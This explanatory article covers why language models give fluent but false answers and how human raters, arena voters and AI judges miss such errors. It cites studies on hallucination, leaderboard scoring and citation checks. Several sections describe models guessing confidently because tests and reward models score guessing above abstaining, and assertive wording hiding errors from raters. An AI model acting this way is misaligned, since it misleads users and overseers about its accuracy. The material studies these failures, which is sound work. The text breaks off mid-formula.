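# Fluent but factually wrong answers from language models, and how human raters check accuracy

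## What a fluent but inaccurate answer is, and who has to judge it

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more text. They write well but also get facts wrong, usually in the same clean prose as the true statements around the error, so readers can't spot the error from the style. People act on these answers. The companies that build the models also pay people to rate answers and use the ratings to compare and train models, so an error that raters miss can count in a model's favour.

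Suppose someone asks a chatbot who discovered penicillin and gets this invented reply:

> Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 at St Mary's Hospital in London, after a mould contaminated one of his culture plates and killed the bacteria around it. He shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain in 1943.

The prize came in 1945. Everything else is right.

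Fluency is how well formed and easy to read a text is, and correcting the year would not change it. Assertiveness is how confidently a text states its claims. The reply is highly assertive, and adding "probably" before the year would make it less so, but the year would still be wrong. Factual accuracy is whether the claims in an answer are true. A claim is a single statement that someone can check on its own. The reply contains about seven claims, one of them false, and whether it counts as wrong or mostly right depends on who scores it and how.

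A claim has support if a given document backs it, whether or not the claim is true. This document, called the reference document, is a text that the rater receives or that the model cites. If the rater has an encyclopedia entry with a misprint that puts Fleming's prize in 1943, the false claim that he won it that year has full support. If the rater has only Fleming's 1929 paper on the mould, even the correct year has no support. Researchers also call support faithfulness, groundedness or attribution. "Hallucination" is the popular word for a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. Because the word covers both problems, it is worth checking whether the testers behind any hallucination rate measured truth or support.

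### Imitative and non-imitative falsehoods

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 model to search the web and cite what it found. They also sorted false statements by cause. An imitative falsehood is one that the training objective encourages, even with unlimited data and computing power. These are usually common misconceptions. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 under one style of prompt answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, a claim that appears often in human writing. A non-imitative falsehood results from a model failing at its objective, and most hallucinations are of this kind. The wrong Nobel year is probably one too, because most texts that give the date give 1945, and a model that had learned them better would have answered correctly.

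A rater may well share the misconception behind an imitative falsehood, and to catch a non-imitative one, the rater has to check details that look ordinary. Nakano and colleagues suspected that WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3 but did not test this directly, because raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations. WebGPT's remaining errors were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources, with few wild inventions.

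In August 2026, the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) asked several language models about fake content and false claims then spreading online. More than one model repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction.

### Why models guess

Some of what a model has to learn, such as spelling, follows patterns, but birthdays don't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates.

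Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the general distribution of language from a large collection of text. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and use the model to sort it, accepting a statement when the model assigns it a probability above a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes is tied to its error rate when it sorts:

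err ≥ 2 × err(sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. It is tiny for birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for every right one. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the data at the threshold, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. So where sorting valid statements from errors is no better than chance, nearly everything the model writes on the subject will be false. The result also gives a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the training text contains no errors.

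Hallucination is not inevitable. A program that gives stored answers to a fixed list of questions and returns "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. Developers train their models further after pretraining, often to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods persist after this training because of how the field scores its tests of models.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability p therefore earns p points on average, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. For example, a blind guess at a birthday is right about one time in 365. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about ten points, with no deduction for its roughly 3,640 false answers, while a model that always abstains scores zero.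 Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Four of the ten used a language model as the grader, which may also mark a confident wrong answer as right.

They propose stating in each question that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the testers want. If p is the probability that a guess is right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and a model should expect to gain from answering only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. (With t at 0.75, the formula gives 3, but the paper mistakenly prints 2.) They want the rule in the mainstream tests because a model that guesses would otherwise keep winning most leaderboards, however many separate hallucination tests researchers added.

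The calculation is indisputable, but it shows only which behaviour earns the higher score. How much of today's hallucination comes from developers pursuing such scores is an empirical question, and approval from human judges is another possible source.

### Users and raters

Users, who ask a model questions for their own purposes, mostly ask because they don't know the answer, so they are poorly placed to notice a wrong one. They see a single reply, perhaps with links. They can follow the links, search elsewhere or ask again, but this takes up some of the time the chatbot was meant to save. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes how people who should have been well placed to catch errors missed them in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries. One example is a book on how AI reshapes reality, in which the New York Times found several made-up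 or misattributed quotations. Lawyers can look up a case and have a strong reason to do it, but *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier.

A rater judges answers for a developer or researcher, usually for pay, as part of evaluating or training a model. Raters work from written instructions and often see two or more answers to the same question. Comparing answers helps a little, because if one gives 1943 and the other 1945, at least one of them is wrong. But raters did not ask the question, may know nothing about the subject, and have other answers to judge. Nakano and colleagues wrote that judging accuracy without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. The leading laboratories still use human raters. Anthropic's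 *System Card* (2026), its report on how it tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid crowd workers. Developers and researchers also use AI judges, which are language models that rate answers in place of people.

Ratings shape models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked batches of four to nine model answers to the same prompt. From these rankings the team trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings by scoring each answer. If one answer scores a point higher than another,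 the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a rater would prefer it. An algorithm then adjusted the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Only the raters judge accuracy in this process. If they prefer a smooth reply with the wrong date to a clumsy one with the right date, the reward model learns that preference, and further training can strengthen it. This risk doesn't prove that RLHF makes models less accurate overall. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

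### Measuring a judge

The most useful number about a rater or an AI judge is the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as right. If a rater checks 200 answers and 40 are wrong, the false positive rate is the share of those 40 that the rater accepts.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 22 | 40 |
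| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The rater judges 174 of the 200 answers correctly, or 87%, but accepts 18 of the 40 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 45%. Because most answers are right, a rater who leans towards accepting them can have high overall accuracy while missing nearly half the errors. As models improve, that overall accuracy rises even if the rater still misses the same share of errors.

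Filling in that table requires knowing which answers are wrong. Researchers can include known-answer claims, whose truth they have already established, without telling raters which ones they are. More often they report inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same labels, corrected for matches expected by chance. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but that figure isn't corrected for chance, and two people choosing between two answers by coin toss would agree half the time. High agreement suggests that the task is clear, but it doesn't show that the labels are right, because two raters who both believe the wrong year, 1943, would give the same label.

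### How often the models of late 2026 are wrong

Published error rates run from under 1% to over 90%, mostly because they divide by different things.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, a model now about a year old, on thousands of prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, using an AI judge that could search the web. Aigazine reports that 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. These figures are compatible: if each claim independently has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims has a 7.7% chance of containing an error.

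OpenAI has published results for its newer models on a harder sample, conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on these conversations Astra makes substantially fewer errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to repeat the particular error a user had flagged. OpenAI warns that error rates on such conversations are far higher than in everyday use. The sample is also incomplete, because users flag only the errors they notice. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports that a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, lowered the factual error rate on OpenAI's internal benchmarks from 53.6% to 16.7%, with the second figure measured at low reasoning effort. Outsiders can't easily check such numbers. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain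 how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

The most alarming percentages come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right, and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and the rest wrongly would score 100%. In June 2026 arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) listed rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Behold Mythos!* noted that month that Fable 5 ranked first for recalling facts but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers, roughly what one would expect if tests reward knowledge and guessing together. The best rates have since fallen a long way. Voss puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then unreleased, at 4.2% in November, the lowest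 among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If it got half of them right, that would be about two wrong answers per hundred questions. Artificial Analysis updated the benchmark that month, so the November and June figures are only loosely comparable.

Models have not improved steadily at abstaining. Anthropic reports that on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. An earlier related model, Claude Mythos Preview, abstained often on one multilingual test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card, gives its results as 12.1% wrong answers and 55.2% "unsure". A user of such a model would see few errors but would get no answer more than half the time.

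Language models also still get some easy questions wrong. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often a model gets easy questions right every time. The leading model, from a rival company, scored 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 4 December 2026).

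## What people vote for on public comparison sites and in search audits

Much of the public evidence on which answers people like comes from websites where anyone can compare two language models for free. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, and the site shows two models' answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they tie or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) points out that this prevents visitors from judging a model by its reputation.

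Voters on public comparison sites ask their own questions, as users do, but they see two answers, as raters often do. They vote for the answer they prefer, for any reason. Accuracy may be one of their reasons, and researchers have to infer from the votes how much it matters.

### From votes to a ranking

Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each language model a strength, written β, and assumes that

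P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead in strength affects that chance in the same way as a lead in reward model scores. Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

If voters like long answers, a model that writes at length will gain strength even when its content is no better. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

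P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ × z)

Here z is the style difference and γ is the weight that voters appear to give it. The software estimates γ together with the strengths. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the aim as finding what people would prefer if every model wrote in the same style.

For length, z starts as (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B), where f is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each answer. An answer of 600 tokens against one of 400 gives 0.2, and so does 300 against 200. The site then standardises the result, so one unit of z is one standard deviation across all the comparisons. It treats headings, lists and bold text the same way.

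The adjustment changed the ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) presents style as part of the reason GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Length had the largest effect of the features in the adjustment. Its published coefficient was 0.249, so between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer wins about 56% of the time. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been the site's default view since May 2025. That project also collected its own votes in two stages. Its estimate for length was 0.17 in the first stage, with an interval that included zero, and 0.39 in the second, so the preference for longer answers is not fixed.

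### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations are a better test of what voters notice than length is, because a longer answer may contain more information, whereas a link to a page that doesn't support the claim gives the reader no evidence.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a tab to Chatbot Arena where both models could search the web. In seven weeks from March to May 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the prompts were requests for a particular fact. The rest were requests for things like recommendations, explanations or analysis.

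Voters tended to choose the answer with more citations. The coefficient was 0.209, which means an answer with a one-unit advantage in citations had a 55% chance of winning. Voters also tended to choose longer answers (0.334), but this preference was weaker on questions that asked for a fact (0.156), presumably because people asking those questions want a short answer.

Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in the answers. They downloaded the pages cited in about 800 conversations and had Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims, pair each claim with its citation, and label whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. They entered the number of pairs with each label in each answer into the Bradley-Terry model.

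Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one with one more unit of either has about a 57% chance of winning. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

The team normalised the difference in citations between the two answers, as the site's style control does, so a unit in these figures measures the relative gap rather than a single citation. Six supporting citations against four count the same as nine against six. On the site's usual scale, one unit is one standard deviation of that relative gap.

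Voters may well count the links without opening them, but other explanations could produce the same numbers. In some of the "irrelevant" citations, the model had drawn an inference that differed only slightly from its source, which even a careful reader could miss. A voter may also have good reason to like a claim with a useless citation if they know the claim is true. And if Gemini often confused supporting with irrelevant pages, its mistakes would make the two coefficients more similar, although human experts did check some of the labels. The lack of a significant effect for contradictions is even harder to interpret, since the estimate may simply be imprecise.

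More citations may also be a sign of a better search. One of Perplexity's models won 63.9% of its comparisons when set to retrieve more material and 57.6% at the medium setting. In a separate test, Miroyan and colleagues hid the citations and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search in the ordinary chat arena. The two versions did about equally well overall, with 143 votes for search, 156 against and 245 ties. On questions that asked for a fact, though, voters preferred the version with search, and this preference must have come from the text because the citations were hidden.

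Answers that cited technical sites, blogs or social media also did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. When the team read some of the losing answers, they found Wikipedia articles that were too broad for the question or too old for a question about recent news. Voters who marked down answers citing Wikipedia therefore weren't necessarily being careless about facts.

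### Researchers vote differently

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar site for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. Their first voters were 102 researchers who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and received an hour of training before voting. The site retrieves 30 relevant passages from papers and gives them to both models, which write plain-text answers with citations. The data now include 20,832 votes.

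An AI model, o4-mini, again judged the citations, this time with two labels: supporting, or irrelevant or contradicting. The coefficients from the two sites look like this:

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | −0.154 (with irrelevant) |
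| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

On SciArena, voters modestly favored answers with better citations. An answer with one unit more of supporting citations than its rival had a 54% probability of winning. The probability was 46% with one unit more of bad citations. The votes were fairly consistent. A second expert who judged the same pairs agreed with the first 82% of the time, and experts who judged a pair again at least two weeks later gave the same verdict 94% of the time.

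Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators from another dataset, ResearchQA. They measured how many citations each answer had and how evenly it spread them over different sources, which they called diversity. On SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. On ResearchQA, diversity raised it by 11.7 points and the number of citations lowered it by 6.5 points.

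This seems to clash with the small positive coefficient for citation count that Zhao and colleagues found in largely the same votes. The results probably differ because the two analyses held different variables fixed. An answer that cites six papers once each has the same diversity as one that cites those six papers twice each. So when diversity is held constant, a higher count mostly means more repetition, which researchers may dislike.

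On ResearchQA, the experts also penalised mismatched references, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. A mismatch is an inline number with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that no inline number points to. It's a real defect and sometimes a sign of an invented source, but a reader can spot it without opening any of the cited papers. The result therefore shows that the experts looked at the references, but not that they checked the claims against the sources.

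Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four AI judges, which could not open the sources. The judges did not penalize mismatched references to a comparable degree, but they were sensitive to how a reference list looks. Their preference for the altered answer fell by 6 to 20 percentage points when the researchers shuffled the words in the titles or put in wrong years, but by only 2 to 4 points when the researchers swapped the web addresses between references, so that the links led to the wrong papers.

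### Expertise, task or method?

Researchers voting on questions in their own field will often recognise the cited paper, and may know what it found without opening it. They also work in a profession where references matter. Their votes therefore aren't good evidence that only experts check citations.

But the tasks also differ. On SciArena both models work from the same passages, so an answer can't gain much from a wider search, and a bad citation is clearly the model's own mistake. On Search Arena each model finds its own pages, so the number of citations partly reflects how much it found. Someone who wants a laptop recommendation may also have less use for a perfect citation than someone reviewing the literature.

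The studies' methods also differed. Zhao and colleagues combined irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category, so contradictions could account for much of that category's negative coefficient. The two teams used different AI models to label support, which is hard to judge. SciArena also removed bold text and lists, so its voters had less formatting to react to.

A fairly simple study could separate these explanations by showing SciArena's pairs to members of the public and Search Arena's pairs to experts. None of the three teams did this. Expertise probably explains some of the gap, but the existing data aren't enough to estimate how much.

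### Bold text, length and vocabulary

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. For each vote, they reconstructed the text on the screen when the person voted and left out anything the models wrote later.

These estimates are changes in the odds of winning, which look bigger than changes in probability. When bold text was the only feature in the model, one standard deviation more of it went with 27% higher odds. Adding headings, lists, emoji and code blocks to the model lowered this to 19%, and adding length and language features lowered it to 11%. In an otherwise even contest, 11% higher odds means a 52.6% chance of winning. The estimates shrink because long answers tend to have more of every feature, and the analysis divides the association with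 winning among features that occur together.

In the full model, length was associated with 8.3% higher odds. A measure of vocabulary variety was associated with a larger increase, 16.8%, which hardly changed across methods. Varied vocabulary is close to what most people mean by good writing, though the measure could also reflect technical terms and more specific content.

Bold text was less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. In the full model, the association was 15.8% when people voted after one question and 3.1% when they voted after several. People who read more may rely less on formatting, but voters choose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

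These small effects can add up to large changes in rank because many models have similar scores. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the live site in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't depend on votes, and found no sign that the adjusted ranking is a better guide to what models can do than the raw one. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability. The correlation was 0.70 with formatting control and 0.64 with the full adjustment. The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error. If formatting had nothing to do with quality, removing its influence should have raised the correlation, so some of what style control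 removes may be a real sign of quality.

### How much accuracy moves votes

None of the studies described so far measured whether the answers were true. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) did, using about 128,000 English comparisons on Arena from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. An AI judge, GLM 5.2, scored each answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy and was told to ignore style, length and tone. A 10 means that every claim the judge could verify was correct. A 6 or 7 allows for a minor error or an unsupported claim, so an otherwise good answer with one wrong date would score roughly in that range.

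When two answers had different scores, the more accurate one won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. When the scores fell in different bands (0–3, 4–6 and 7–10), it won 64% of the time. So accuracy matters to voters, but the less accurate answer still often wins.

Fradkin and colleagues then estimated the effect of accuracy with style and the identity of the model held fixed. For a voter with average tastes, and leaving aside cases where the voter rejects both answers:

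- an answer that scores 10 beats one that scores 7 about 57% of the time
- an answer that scores 7 beats one that scores 3 about 73% of the time
- an answer one standard deviation longer beats a shorter one about 60% of the time

Voters are much better at avoiding bad answers than at telling a good answer from a perfect one. A model loses many votes for serious errors but few for a small error in an otherwise sound answer. Small errors are also the kind that matters most for fluent text from strong models, since most of what those models write is right.

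According to the coefficients, a drop in accuracy from 10 to 7 lowers an answer's score on the model's scale by 0.29, while one standard deviation of extra length raises it by 0.39. The net gain is 0.10, so the longer answer with the minor error should beat the shorter, fully accurate one about 52% of the time. However, judging by the spread of lengths in the sample, the longer answer would have to be roughly three times as long.

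Tentative wording made little difference. An answer that used it would win about 47.5% of the time against an otherwise identical one that didn't.

Voters also varied a lot in how much weight they gave accuracy. The model estimates that 16% gave it none, assuming that nobody prefers errors. Without that assumption, a model in which 10% of voters mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the data just as well. This could happen even if nobody wanted false answers, because some voters may have been judging poems or jokes, and some of the accuracy scores were wrong.

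A second AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, put answers in the same band as the first 81% of the time, but it agreed with fewer than half of the middle scores. Random scoring mistakes by the AI judge usually make accuracy look less important to voters than it is. Mistakes that the judge shares with voters make accuracy look more important, because when a plausible false statement fools both, the study records an accurate answer that won a vote. The results are therefore least informative about the most convincing errors.

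### The 2023 audit of search engines

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) had people rate answers and then check the sources. It tested four services that answered questions with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. The answers were collected in February and March 2023, so the figures don't describe today's products, but the method is still instructive.

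Each service received 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. The raters were 34 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had passed a qualification test. They first rated how fluent and how useful each answer seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Then they judged whether the cited pages supported each sentence.

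Raters gave the answers an average of 4.48 for fluency and 4.50 for usefulness. Yet they found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and that only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

| Service | Usefulness (1 to 5) | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
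| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Usefulness ratings were lowest for the service with the most reliable citations and highest for the one with the least reliable. Across the four services, the correlation between usefulness and the share of supporting citations was −0.96. That correlation is strong, but it rests on only four data points, and the highest and lowest usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3.

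Liu and colleagues think this happened because some services copied more from their sources than others, not because people like bad citations. A sentence copied from a web page is nearly always supported by that page, but it may not answer the question. For example, one essay question asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society. Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution and cited them accurately, but the raters rightly found this unhelpful. A service that copied less could write a more relevant answer, but it was more likely to say something its sources didn't support.

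The high average is more worrying because people who had not yet checked the answers found them helpful and informative, even though about half the sentences lacked full support. Liu and colleagues measured support, not truth, so many of the unsupported sentences may have been correct, but the raters could not have known which ones from reading the answer.

### What votes can't show

People choose whether to visit a comparison site and then whether to vote. On Search Arena, there was about one vote for every two conversations. People who enjoy comparing chatbots may not have the same tastes as people who use one to ask about a rash or a tax form. Voters also have nothing at stake if they pick the wrong answer.

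Voters' standards also change. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes for a given pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It rose even when they followed the same voter over time, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation. The stronger model's share of clear wins showed no trend in 2024, which is reassuring for rankings. But votes are a poor way to tell whether answers have become good enough, because people seem to expect more once they have seen better models.

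The influence of style is hard to interpret for a different reason. A clear structure can help a reader, and a model that understands a subject better may also explain it at greater length. Arena similarly warns, about its adjustment for tone, that a positive tone may go together with better answers. The coefficients describe which features winning answers tend to have. They don't show how votes would change if someone made a particular answer longer or added three links.

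It is also unclear which voters checked the citations. The data that Miroyan and colleagues describe include the conversations, the votes and the pages that the models retrieved, but not which links the voters opened. Liu and colleagues' paid raters needed about four minutes for each answer with citations, and probably few voters do anything similar for free. To find out how a citation affects a reader who doesn't open it, researchers have to change the citations and keep the rest of the answer the same, as some experiments on sources and explanations have done.

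## Experiments that vary confidence, length and citations

Several teams have run experiments that vary the tone, length, explanations and links in answers, mostly using models from 2024 or earlier. The results show how these features change what people believe and help explain why people accept false answers.

### Why a false answer might appeal

People may mistake ease of reading for truth. Processing fluency is psychologists' term for the ease with which someone takes in information. It depends on the reader as well as the text, but it should be high for well-written prose. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested 229 students on 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background in colours that made them easier or harder to read. Students judged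 the harder statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often.

Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found that printing statements in easy-to-read colours had a small effect on whether people judged them true, at 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 for having seen a statement before. The usual explanation, which *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* sets out, is that people learn from experience that statements that are easy to process are more often true. They can also unlearn this. Silva and colleagues taught participants to associate ease with falsehood, and the training worked better when the ease came from colour than from repetition.

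According to *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, repetition doesn't make statements seem truer to people who were thinking about accuracy when they first read them. If the same is true of good writing, raters who are looking for errors may be less swayed by it than ordinary users.

Readers may also take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Someone who states a date without hesitation often does know it, and readers may give a chatbot the same credit. Technical vocabulary could work in a similar way, by suggesting an expert author. If so, errors should be hardest to notice in complex language, whereas they should be hardest to notice in simple language if text seems true because it is easy to read.

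Checking also takes effort. A reader has to look up whether Fleming won his Nobel Prize in 1943, but can see the answer's tone and length immediately. Even someone who cares about accuracy may therefore judge the answer by its tone and length. If effort is the main obstacle, people should catch many more errors when checking is easy.

People may just dislike hearing "I don't know". This would explain a preference for false answers even among people who aren't fooled by them.

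### Assertive and complex wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, began by examining what an overall rating measures. They took 900 texts, written by four language models or by people, that summarised news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error:

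- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- opinions or offers of action that a chatbot shouldn't give
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresentation of information in the prompt
- self-contradiction

A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt had much smaller effects, and four types had none, though these were also the rarest. Factual errors may have had a small effect because raters didn't mind them or didn't notice them.

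Hosking and colleagues also included some answers to the wrong prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less true, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked them as factually wrong more often. The team suspects that people form a quick impression of an answer and let it affect every other judgement. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tendency. Its evaluators often confused correctness with relevance and other criteria, and relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. That study is mainly interpretive, so it is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it.

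For the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions. They told some models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively, as if they knew the topic very well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. In other cases they asked for technical terms and long words, or for the language one would use with a child. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 answers for seven types of error, leaving out the three rarest.

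The instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers actually contained. To estimate this, the authors checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which the crowdworkers and the authors found factual errors. The last column divides the crowdworkers' rate by the authors'.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Authors | Ratio |
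|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowdworkers reported far fewer errors than the authors in every case, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. The same was true of answers that misrepresented the prompt. Complexity made little difference to the ratio of crowdworker-reported to author-reported errors, so these results support neither of the opposite predictions about simple and complex language.

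The reported percentages are consistent with only about 50 to 60 answers per instruction. The 12.5% and 24.6% for low and high assertiveness are probably 6 and 14 answers, a difference that could easily be chance. But the main finding doesn't depend on that difference. Crowdworkers reported less than a third as many errors in the assertive answers, so they would have missed more there even if both kinds of answer had contained equally many.

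More seriously, the instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their style. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model instructed to be cautious replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. The same model gave a recipe when instructed to be assertive. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and the refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24%. The authors also served as the experts in their own experiment, so their expectations may have influenced their labels.

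Overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with crowdworkers' ratings of assertiveness and 0.53 with their ratings of complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run either way, since people may see a good answer as more assertive. The wording of the question makes this more likely, because it asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was, and people will probably call an answer persuasive if they think it is good.

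Crowdworkers were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. That isn't long to read two answers, check their facts and look for six other types of error, so they probably missed some errors because they put too little effort into checking.

All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and a fifth of their ordinary answers contained factual errors. A rater today would often see fewer and subtler errors. It is unknown whether an assertive tone hides those errors equally well.

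### Stated confidence and longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) came closer to isolating confidence. The study compared two estimates of the chance that an answer was right. One was the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which users don't normally see. The other came from people who had read the question and the model's explanation.

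The team used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o mini for trivia. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions. They could not look up the trivia answers.

Estimates like these can fail in two ways. They can be too high or too low overall, which is a failure of calibration. The team measured it with this formula:

calibration error = Σ (n_m / N) × |conf_m − acc_m|

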